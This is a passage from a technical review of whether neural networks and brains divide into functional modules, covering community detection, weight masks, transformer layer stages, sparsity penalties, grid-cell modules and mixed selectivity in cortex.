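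Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, first showed that small groups can disappear inside larger ones. Good and colleagues illustrate this with 24 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node is linked to every other node in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.8674, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.8712. This happens because of the chance term in Q. In a graph this large, only 0.92 links are expected between any two groups, so even one link counts as more than chance. Adding more groups to the ring makes the problem worse, although nothing inside the existing groups has changed. For the same reason, maximising Q could find a module in a small network and miss an identical one in a large network.

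No community detection algorithm is best for all graphs. Peel and colleagues proved that all such algorithms are equally accurate when averaged over every possible problem. They also proved that the links alone cannot determine the true groups, because different processes with different groups can produce the same graph. One algorithm may well be best for a restricted class of graphs, such as gene networks, but a researcher has to know something about how the graph arose to choose it. For trained networks, there is little agreement about what to assume.

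Comparing the network with copies whose weights have been shuffled fixes the first fault, because the copies have just as many possible divisions and are therefore just as likely to score well by luck. It does not fix the others. A network can score higher than all its shuffled copies and still have thousands of equally good divisions, because the test compares only the best scores, not which neurons are grouped together. Clustering the copies with the same k does not show whether k was too small, and the algorithm's assumptions apply to every copy too.

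The null model also requires a choice about what to hold fixed. Filan and colleagues' shuffles keep the weights of each layer but not the total strength of each neuron's links, which the chance term in Q accounts for. A network might therefore differ from its shuffles because a few neurons have unusually strong connections. Filan and colleagues also tried shuffling only the weights that had survived pruning, keeping the pattern of links fixed. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled ones, which shows that the strengths of the remaining links matter as well as their pattern.

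### Masks that select weights by task

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object that clusters of connections need not correspond to functions. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman later reached a similar conclusion from networks built with separate halves. Csordás and colleagues also doubt that neurons are the right things to group. They compare a neuron to a wire, which two computations can share while different weights perform each one.

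Their alternative starts from a function and looks for the weights it needs. They train a network as usual, freeze its weights, and choose a task, such as addition in a network that has learned to add and multiply. Each weight gets a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9. A second round of training repeatedly samples on-or-off masks from these probabilities, measures how well the masked network does the task, and adjusts the probabilities to keep performance high with as few weights as possible. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. Masks can delete weights but not rescale them, because rescaling could give the network an ability it never had.

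Choosing which weights to keep is still a form of training, so the resulting mask might isolate a subnetwork that can do the task but that the intact network does not use for it. Inverting the mask tests this by deleting the selected weights and keeping the rest. If the network then fails at the task but can still do others, the intact network did depend on those weights.

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it applies the same weights whenever it performs the same function. They found a good deal of specialisation. In a network that added or multiplied two-digit numbers, the two operations shared weights mainly in the input and output layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

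To test for reuse, they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned two adders, whereas a programmer would write one and call it twice. The table shows accuracy after deleting the weights that each pair needs; the intact networks scored 100% on both. An LSTM processes its input over several steps, so it could use one adder twice.

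| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those needed for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a strict double dissociation between two sets of weights that compute the same function. A researcher who saw only the effects of the damage might conclude that the network has modules for two different abilities. In these experiments, whether weights were shared depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks do not easily learn to route data from different places to a common module, because the weights that move data also transform it.

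A language task gave a similar result. The networks had learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on a set of commands that included "jump" only on its own. In the LSTM, the mask deleted almost half of the output weights for the jump move. The network had apparently stored some weights for particular combinations, rather than relying only on a general rule for "twice" that would work with every verb.

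Csordás and colleagues also used masks to find weights in image classifiers that served a single class. When they deleted the weights needed only for aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found no class-specific clusters. The two studies used different networks, but their results are compatible if the weights that serve one class are scattered across many clusters. In that case, neither method would recover the other's modules.

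### What has been done on transformers

Filan and colleagues' graph does not carry over directly to a transformer, because no single weight joins a neuron in one layer to a neuron in another. Components affect one another only through the shared list of numbers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore calculates how well the directions in which one component writes match the directions that a later component reads:

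C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the first component writes with, R is the matrix the second reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two MLP neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions are random, the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the length of the shared list. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with a list of 768 numbers, this average is 0.0013. Across the models Wang mapped, 70 to 89% of attention-head pairs were far from the chance level, some well above and others well below.

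Wang then applied community detection to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found five groups, with a Q of 0.283. One group contained all five of the model's induction heads, which let the model continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Ablating that group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy this way, which is unsurprising because the group included every induction head. The clustering is more informative because it put these heads together without any data on what they do. If the groups were equally large, five heads assigned at random would all land in the same group less than once in 600 tries.

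Connections did predict a function here, although only for one well-known ability in a small model. Ten runs of the clustering algorithm gave similar groups, with an average agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance. Those runs all used the same trained model, so they don't show that training from another seed would produce the same groups. The chance level for C applies to single pairs of components, so it does not determine how high Q would be in a shuffled map.

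The evidence is weaker for MLP neurons in larger models. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) divided each MLP layer of the language model Mistral 7B into 128 equal-sized clusters of neurons with similar incoming weights. They also selected the neurons that were unusually active for particular kinds of text, such as biology or computer code. The clusters matched these selections better in the early and late layers than in the middle. But selections for different kinds of text overlapped in a similar pattern in a model with random weights. Some of the apparent organisation must therefore come from similarities between the texts, and a study could easily attribute it to training without comparing against an untrained model.

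The largest search so far also uses community detection, but it links neurons by when they matter to the model's predictions instead of by their weights. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, estimated which MLP neurons most affected each prediction, and linked neurons that were important together more often than their individual frequencies would explain. To avoid missing small groups, they repeated the clustering at six levels of detail and pooled the results. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing almost all other MLP neurons in the same layers largely preserved the prediction.

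Thousands of groups passed the test on some prompts. One group consists of six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but keeping only the group and four other neurons changed the probability by just 0.08. Those four rank among the most important neurons in their layers for more than 20% of prompts.

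The evidence that these groups have a function is much stronger than it is for clusters of weights, but the groups do not divide the model into parts. Groups found at different resolutions can overlap, and many have fewer than ten neurons and handle a single word or phrase. A group could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more of the model's 32 layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues think that the method missed some groups, and that other predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small group to explain.

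## Modules that are built in or encouraged by training pressure

Besides looking for groups in a finished network, researchers can build in a border before training, or change what training rewards, and see whether the network's functions divide accordingly. With a built-in border, they still have to find out which functions end up on each side. The other approach starts without a border and uses a penalty or a changing task to favour networks that divide. Modules might also appear in ordinary training, without either intervention. Those modules would bear most directly on existing language models, but induced ones are easier to interpret because the experimenter controls the cause.

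### Branches in image classifiers

The designers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. The branches exchange nothing until after the second layer. After training, one branch held detectors for black-and-white edges and the other held detectors for broad patches of colour. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues report the same division between edges and colour in retrained copies of AlexNet, in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The division therefore passes the test of recurrence. In AlexNet's later layers, they saw only dozens of small clusters, which they could not confidently tell from noise.

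InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each. In one early layer, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contains all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. In the next layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contains all 30 detectors for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes. If each detector were placed in a random neuron, the probability of the first result would be about (32/256)⁹, less than one in a hundred million, and the probability of the second about (96/480)³⁰, less than one in 10²⁰. Chance would be a poor explanation even if Voss and colleagues had looked through thousands of branches and families of detectors before choosing these.

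Patch size alone doesn't explain this specialisation. Neurons in these two branches receive input from a larger patch of the image than their neighbours do, which might suit some features better. But the two layers contain similar features at the same scale, and the large-patch branch specialises in colour in one layer and curves in the other. Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in training, in which the early part of a branch benefits from forming features that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on those features.

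They also suspected that branches only bring out a division that unbranched networks already have. To test this, they applied singular value decomposition to the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, ignoring the weights' signs. This method finds the main patterns in how neurons connect. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to follow frequency, or how fine a detail a neuron detects. This suggested that a network with more branches would divide by frequency too. A small classifier with four branches did, with high-frequency black-and-white detectors in one branch, mid-frequency and mostly black-and-white detectors in another, mid-frequency colour detectors in the third and low-frequency colour detectors in the fourth.

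So neurons in an unbranched layer tend to connect to others of a similar kind. But the test does not show that the layer contains two separate groups, because singular value decomposition arranges neurons along a line and would do so even if they formed a smooth gradient.

### Stages in transformers

Engineers also choose the borders between a transformer's layers. Consecutive layers may form larger stages with distinct jobs, but nobody builds those stages in. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia language models, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting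 one.

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages to explain these and other measurements:

| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention heads draw more on nearby tokens, and the model breaks without its first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning | Small classifiers can read more from the activations, but the model's provisional prediction barely improves |
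| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are densest in the last layers |

They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can run at once. The measurements are averages over many tokens, so a particular kind of token might not follow the average pattern.

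*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports sharper borders in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Researchers took every block of consecutive layers and either skipped it or ran it twice. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. A similar border appeared around layer 25, and the layers after it could be skipped with little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on a set of exam questions. The similarity between layers' activations, a quite different measure, also changed sharply at these borders.

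Other studies divide the layers differently. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) describes three stages that turn language into concepts, reason with them, and turn the result back into language. Some of the reasoning layers seem to be idle. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly a study of Qwen3, contrasts outer layers that preserve and route information with middle layers that transform it. These accounts all distinguish the two ends of a model from its middle, but they differ on the number of stages.

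*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) goes further and names layers after parts of the brain. It calls layers 1 and 2 the "brainstem", layers 8 to 11 the "cortical core", and four later layers the "motor cortex". It compares layers 14 and 17, which make the model worse, to the appendix. The names depend largely on how badly damage hurts the model and how quickly it recovers, and neither is enough to identify what a layer does. We saw the same problem with the few weights whose removal makes some models collapse.

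Even a well-established stage would be something like a shared processing step, not a part dedicated to a particular ability, because text about chemistry and text about cooking pass through the same layers in the same order.

### How separate do two halves have to be?

Branches do not communicate with each other for a few layers. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) instead varied how much two halves of a network communicated, to see when the halves would perform different functions.

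Each half had 100 densely connected neurons and saw its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The task divides neatly, because each half can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other half: whether the other digit is odd or even. A fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible links ran between the halves in each direction. For this design, the modularity score Q is

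Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which is 0 when the halves are fully connected to each other and 0.5, its maximum, when they are not connected at all.

Béna and Goodman measured the specialisation of each half in three ways. One was to retrain its output connections and see how well it could name each digit. The activity of 100 neurons contains so much raw information about the image that even an untrained half would do well on this test, so they first passed the activity through a bottleneck of five neurons. They also trained masks that kept the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit, and counted how many of those weights lay in each half. Finally, they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar the activity in each half remained. From each measure they calculated

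specialisation = (own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit)

A half that deals only with its own digit scores 1, and one that deals equally with both scores 0.

| Links in each direction | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or no specialisation |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | The mask measure starts to rise substantially |
| About 100 | 0.49 | The other two measures start to rise |

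A likely reason is that even 100 links can carry far more than the one bit the task requires. As long as the links have spare capacity, nothing in training discourages the two halves from sharing the work of recognising both digits.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with 25 neurons in each half and used ablation instead of masks. Specialisation was again weak even when Q was above 0.4. Halves specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then helps with the other. They specialised more when the images came from different sets of letters. When both halves saw both images, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared once a half was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

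Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many links, it dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. If the images were noisy, it kept falling, because each time step brought new information worth sharing. When only one digit was visible, both halves began to specialise in that digit. Measuring such a network at a single time step could therefore give a misleading picture of its parts.

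These results are a reason not to infer function from wiring alone. At a Q of 0.35, only about 15% of the links from each half lead to the other, yet the halves hardly specialise. In the most clusterable digit networks that Filan and colleagues trained, the corresponding figure was 70%. The comparison is rough, because they divided each network into twelve groups and counted the strength of links as well as their number. Still, groups so weakly separated give little reason to expect separate functions. Béna and Goodman conclude that even a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough to identify its functional modules.

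Wiring can still be a useful clue despite the experiment. Wang's communication map of GPT-2 small had a Q of only 0.283, yet all five induction heads fell into one group. Béna and Goodman studied one artificial task in very small networks, and they acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure. But anyone who finds a structural module still has to test what it does.

### Changing goals and the cost of wiring

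If separation alone has little effect, something else may have to favour a division of labour. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, point to two causes from research on evolution. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that modular networks can emerge when goals change by recombining the same sub-goals. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed that selection for lower connection costs can also produce modular networks.

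Suppose a network must report whether a pattern appears on both the left and the right of an image, and the goal later changes to reporting whether it appears on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side has to change only the step that combines their results. A network that mixes the two sides throughout may have to change many more connections. When the goal keeps switching, networks with separate detectors recover faster each time, so selection favours them. If successive goals had nothing in common, these networks could not reuse their detectors and would lose this advantage.

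When training penalizes connections, each link must improve performance by more than the penalty it adds. Links between detectors that don't depend on each other's results are the least likely to do so. But the same penalty can encourage sharing, because if two tasks have a step in common, computing it once takes fewer connections than computing it twice.

Modularity may also emerge without simulated evolution. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, become more modular when they learn several tasks, or learn incrementally, than when they learn a single task.

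Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, made long connections more expensive than short ones. They placed 400 neurons of a recurrent network on a square grid and trained it on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. For each weight *w* between two of these neurons at distance *d*, they added a penalty

λ(1 + A·d)|w|

to the error that training reduces. Here λ sets the strength of the whole penalty and A the extra cost of distance. The training program could also swap the positions of two neurons if that lowered the cost. Otherwise, a network that already performed well with long connections might never reorganise.

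About 100 neurons did most of the computation, and those with similar functions lay next to one another. Liu and colleagues compared this arrangement with 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons' positions. The network with the distance penalty was far more clustered than the shuffles, unlike networks with no penalty or with a plain L1 penalty, which ignores distance. At the same sparsity, the network with the distance penalty performed no worse than those with plain L1.

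However, this comparison tests where functional groups lie, not whether they exist. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no meaningful position, because exchanging two of them along with all their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Earlier work had found groups of neurons with similar functions in recurrent networks trained on such tasks without any spatial penalty. The penalty added a match between such groups, their locations and their wiring.

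Modules induced this way can also correspond to recognisable jobs. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a similar penalty to small networks that learned to move around a grid. Separate modules developed for movement along each axis, and the researchers confirmed these roles by changing the trained weights. In two environments where the network had to avoid moving obstacles, a strong penalty made the modules completely independent. When the network instead had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules still used the information about which key was correct, because both needed it. Stronger penalties moderately reduced how often the networks succeeded.

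Training can push a network towards modules without penalising long connections. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, attribute modularity to a penalty based on Poisson noise. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived exact conditions on the data that determine whether each neuron represents a single variable in networks that save energy and whose activity cannot be negative. As their title indicates, the range of the variables matters more than whether they are independent.

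### Five rules and a sparsity penalty

Shi and colleagues tested a plain penalty on weight size, without giving neurons positions or defining modules in advance. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule had its own outputs, but the hidden layers had no branches.

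After training, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer whose removal changed the output most. The evidence for separate parts comes from what the selected weights can do on their own and how much the selections for different rules overlap.

To measure the overlap, they worked out what share of each weight's importance belonged to each rule. If these shares are p₁ to p₅, the weight's score is

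z = (p₁² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight scores 0 if it matters equally for all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally for only two, and 1 if it matters for only one. The specialisation of a block (the weights leading into one hidden layer) is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting more.

The median score in the deepest block over 30 training runs was 0.277 with no penalty. It rose to 0.481 with an L1 penalty of strength 1 and to 0.883 at strength 5, then levelled off at 0.874 at strength 10. A weight with 95% of its importance for one rule and 5% for another would score about 0.88. The first block remained much less specialised even with a penalty. At strength 5, the deepest block reached 0.516 after 1,000 rounds of training and kept specialising until training ended at 5,000 rounds.

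An L2 penalty produced less specialisation in the deeper blocks than an L1 penalty of the same strength, and it left much larger sets of important weights. L1 pushes many weights to zero, while L2 mostly just shrinks them. This fits the idea that networks develop specialised parts when connections are scarce.

L1 had looked much less promising in Filan and colleagues' study, where none of the networks trained with it were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The two results are compatible because a set of weights can serve one rule without belonging to a group of neurons with few connections to the rest.

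The selected weights were less independent than one might infer from a score of 0.883. When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights for one rule, the network largely preserved that rule and did worse on the others. They measured the difference in a further experiment where one rule counted five times as much as the others during training (strength 5). On a scale where 1 is the intact network's accuracy, the two most favourable cases were only about 0.16 to 0.19 more accurate on the rule that the set of weights was selected for than on the other four. The gap may be small partly because they counted correct binary digits, and a wrong answer can still have many digits right.

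The design may also explain where the specialised weights are found. The deepest block lies just before the separate outputs. If a penalty removes most connections to those outputs, many neurons in the last hidden layer may serve only one rule, and the weights leading into them would then be specific to that rule too. This would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that whether networks share weights depends heavily on where the inputs and outputs are. Shi and colleagues list the predefined rules and separate outputs among the limits of their study.

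They also tested whether the parts could be reused. To compute a(a + b), they either ran the addition weights first and fed the result, together with a, into the multiplication weights, or computed a² and ab separately and added them. With penalties of strength 5 or 10, both methods matched or exceeded the intact network's accuracy on that rule, without retraining. The parts can therefore be reused in new combinations, but the researchers connected them, and the experiment does not show that the network combines its own parts this way. The same recombination also worked in networks without a penalty, although their parts used many more weights.

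### Sharp modules from smooth gradients

Functional modules can also form where the wiring has no border. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, Nature, 2025) models grid cells, which help animals keep track of their location. Each grid cell fires at many places, which together form a triangular grid. The spacing of the grid increases in jumps along one axis of the brain region that contains the cells, and cells with the same spacing form a module. Yet the cells' other measured properties change smoothly along that axis.

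In the model, neurons on a sheet compete with their neighbours, which creates repeating patterns of activity. When the range of this interaction increased smoothly along the sheet, the spacing of the pattern did too, and no modules formed. Khona and colleagues then added a second interaction that was slightly wider than the first and had the same range everywhere. The sheet divided into a few sharply bordered modules, each much larger than the range of either interaction.

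They call the mechanism peak selection. At each point *x* on the sheet, the pattern takes the spatial frequency *k* (the inverse of the spacing) that maximises

F(k) + G(k, x)

F comes from the fixed interaction and has many narrow peaks, like a comb. G comes from the changing interaction and has one broad peak that moves gradually as *x* changes. As this peak moves, the highest point of F + G stays on one narrow peak for a while, then jumps to the next. Each narrow peak corresponds to one module.

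In the simplest version of the model, the ratios between neighbouring spacings begin 2/1, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4. One animal's grid cells had spacings of 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 centimetres, which give ratios of 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25. These are close to 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4, but there are only three of them, and the researchers chose the best-fitting value of one free parameter. They also report good matches to other animals. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* describes an earlier model that predicts a constant ratio of about 1.7, whereas the average in experiments is about 1.42.

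The modules in the model also function independently. When all of them received the same signal about the animal's speed, the pattern in each moved at its own rate, and the rate changed abruptly at the border. Silencing one module for 50 milliseconds did not disturb its neighbours. But the connections are just as continuous across a border as within a module, so a researcher with only a map of the wiring could easily miss the division. The lack of borders in cortical tissue, which counts against the cortical column as an anatomical unit, therefore does not by itself rule out a functional one. Béna and Goodman found the reverse problem in networks whose wiring was clearly divided but whose functions were not.

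MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a testable prediction of the model, that no gene or cell property may change abruptly where the grid spacing does. The mechanism is less directly relevant to language models, because Khona and colleagues set the connections by hand instead of training them, and the neurons in a transformer layer do not lie on a sheet where each interacts mainly with its neighbours.

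### From induced modules to ordinary training

Penalised networks show that modular solutions exist and need not perform much worse. Ordinary training may miss them because it rewards accuracy, and many arrangements of weights are equally accurate. The best evidence for this is that the networks Shi and colleagues trained without a penalty learned the same five rules but divided the work much less.

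Ordinary training can also produce modules. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that groups of specialised neurons can form without any anatomical constraint in networks that learn complex behaviour, such as responding differently to the same thing in different contexts. This happened only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning a few variables were enough to describe it. So the data can encourage modules, much as a penalty does in other networks.

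Large language models differ from these small networks in ways that could make them more or less modular. They learn many tasks at once, which seems to encourage modules. But engineers commonly train them with weight decay, which shrinks weights without removing many of them, much like the L2 penalty that did less to separate the five rules. We therefore can't infer how modular a language model is from how a small network responds to a penalty.

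Networks with induced modules are also useful for testing detection methods, as Jonas and Kording recommended. Soligo and colleagues applied a standard community detection algorithm to their navigation networks, but it wrongly split some of the modules, even though the divisions were obvious in a diagram of the weights. A modified version recovered them. A method that fails on such clear cases deserves little trust on a language model. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on ordinary networks, because a strong penalty removes most of the connections that make those networks hard to divide.

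## Modules as groups of neurons and as subspaces

Most methods for finding modules sort neurons into groups. But two abilities could both use every neuron in a layer and still be separate if each depends on its own subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activity. Researchers who examined or deleted neurons one group at a time would miss the division. Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem for more than a decade, because many neurons in the cortex respond to several unrelated things.

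### Do cortical neurons come in types?

A cell with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of variables, such as what the animal hears and which way it is about to move. A population of such cells can still contain functional types. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes categorical from category-free populations. In a categorical population, for example, half the cells might respond to tone and choice in one fixed proportion, and the other half to reward and movement. Every cell is mixed, but there are two clear types. In a category-free population, the proportions vary from cell to cell without gaps.

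Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sounds and flashes. They represented each neuron's responses as a vector of response features and measured the angle between each vector and its nearest neighbours. If the neurons came in types, the vectors would cluster, and these angles would be smaller than among random vectors. They found no such clustering. But the population's activity varied along different dimensions during decisions and during movement, so a population without types can still use different subspaces for different parts of a task.

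In 2019 Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the rat orbitofrontal cortex, using a task that combined judging odours with rewards of different sizes. They also changed the test, because if some response features vary much more than others, the arrows bunch along the directions of greatest variation even when there are no types. They compared their cells with random points from a cloud stretched in the same way as the data, and the cells still bunched more than the points did. Each group of cells matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Cells that project to the striatum, a structure below the cortex, carried mainly one variable, a measure of value. This last finding is the most persuasive because it links a type found from activity to one defined by anatomy.

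The two results might differ because they come from different brain areas. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied one method to 43 regions of the mouse cortex. They used the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of mice turning a wheel, which Le Merre and colleagues also analysed. For each of 13,733 cells, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome and whisker movement. They ran k-means on the cells of each region and scored how well separated the clusters were. For comparison, they did the same with points drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data, the kind of null model that Hirokawa and colleagues also used.

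Only three regions showed more clustering than the null model: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Even in the visual cortex, some convincing-looking clusters also appeared in the random samples. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive regions (correlation −0.63). When Posani and colleagues pooled cells from the regions that had not exceeded the null model, clusters reappeared across the somatomotor regions and across the cortex as a whole, but not across the prefrontal regions. The cortex therefore divides labour at a larger scale than the region, while most regions show no types within them.

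The study appeared in Nature in 2026. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior researchers, calls specialised neurons the exception. However, the study doesn't refute Hirokawa and colleagues. Confidence was not among its eight variables, so it could not have found types that differ in how they respond to confidence. It could also have missed weak clusters, because its model explained on average only 16% of the variation in a cell's activity and a region needed only 50 suitable cells to be included. Fusi acknowledges in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

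### What mixing is good for

Fusi has a theoretical reason to expect mixing. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that highly specialised neurons limit what a linear readout can do. A linear readout adds up the neurons' activities, each multiplied by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose neuron *c* is 1 for red things and 0 for blue ones, and neuron *s* is 1 for circles and 0 for squares. No weighted sum of *c* and *s* can pick out red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. A third neuron, *m*, that fires only for red circles solves the problem, because

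c + s − 2m

equals 1 for red squares and blue circles and 0 for the other two. There are 16 ways to sort the four combinations into "respond" and "don't respond". The two specialists allow 14 of them, and adding the mixed neuron allows all 16.

Clustering also limits the dimensionality of a population's activity. If the neurons fall into *k* groups, each made up of neurons that respond identically, their joint activity can vary in at most *k* dimensions, however many neurons there are. Posani and colleagues found that regions with stronger clustering had lower-dimensional activity. Yet in every region they examined, a linear readout could perform more than 90% of the classifications they tried, so the clusters in the sensory regions were evidently too loose to restrict the readout much.

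There may be other reasons for mixing. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes represent information more reliably, regardless of the task. Anne Churchland, who worked on the parietal study, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organise because axons don't have to find precise targets.

### Networks that learn many tasks

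Researchers can test whether a type of neuron matters in an artificial network by deleting neurons of that type. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one, called Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it receives two stimuli and must respond in the direction of the stronger one. For each neuron and task, the researchers measured the task variance, which is how much the neuron's activity varies across trials of that task. A neuron whose activity is the same on every trial has a task variance of zero, so it can't carry information about which response to give.

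They compared two tasks, A and B, with the fractional task variance:

FTV = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A neuron's fractional task variance is 1 if its activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0.5 if its variance is three times as large in A as in B. Yang and colleagues found clusters of neurons with similar variances across the 20 tasks, and deleting a cluster mainly impaired the tasks in which its neurons varied most.

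The clusters appeared when the neurons' non-linear function was softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose output is always positive, but not when it was tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) repeated the comparison with 11 of these tasks and 256 neurons. For Anti and DM1, 74% of the neurons in the softplus network had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

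A likely explanation is that a tanh network can rotate its activity at little cost. Let *a* be a signal that task A needs and *b* a signal that task B needs:

| Arrangement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the neurons | a | b |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71(a − b) | 0.71(a + b) |

In the rotated arrangement, both neurons vary equally in both tasks (if the signals are equally variable), so each has an FTV of 0. The two signals are still completely separate. A later layer can recover *a* by adding the two activities and multiplying by 0.71, and *b* by subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71. But neuron 1 is negative whenever *b* exceeds *a*, which isn't possible for a softplus neuron without a constant offset. Tanh neurons can be negative, and for small inputs tanh is almost a straight line (tanh 0.3 is 0.29), so a rotated tanh network computes nearly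 the same thing as the original. Little in training then favors the aligned version.

Deleting neurons in the rotated network would be misleading. Without neuron 1, the readouts for *a* and *b* both receive (a + b)/2, so performance on both tasks drops. But removing the direction that carries *a* leaves *b* unchanged.

### Dynamical motifs

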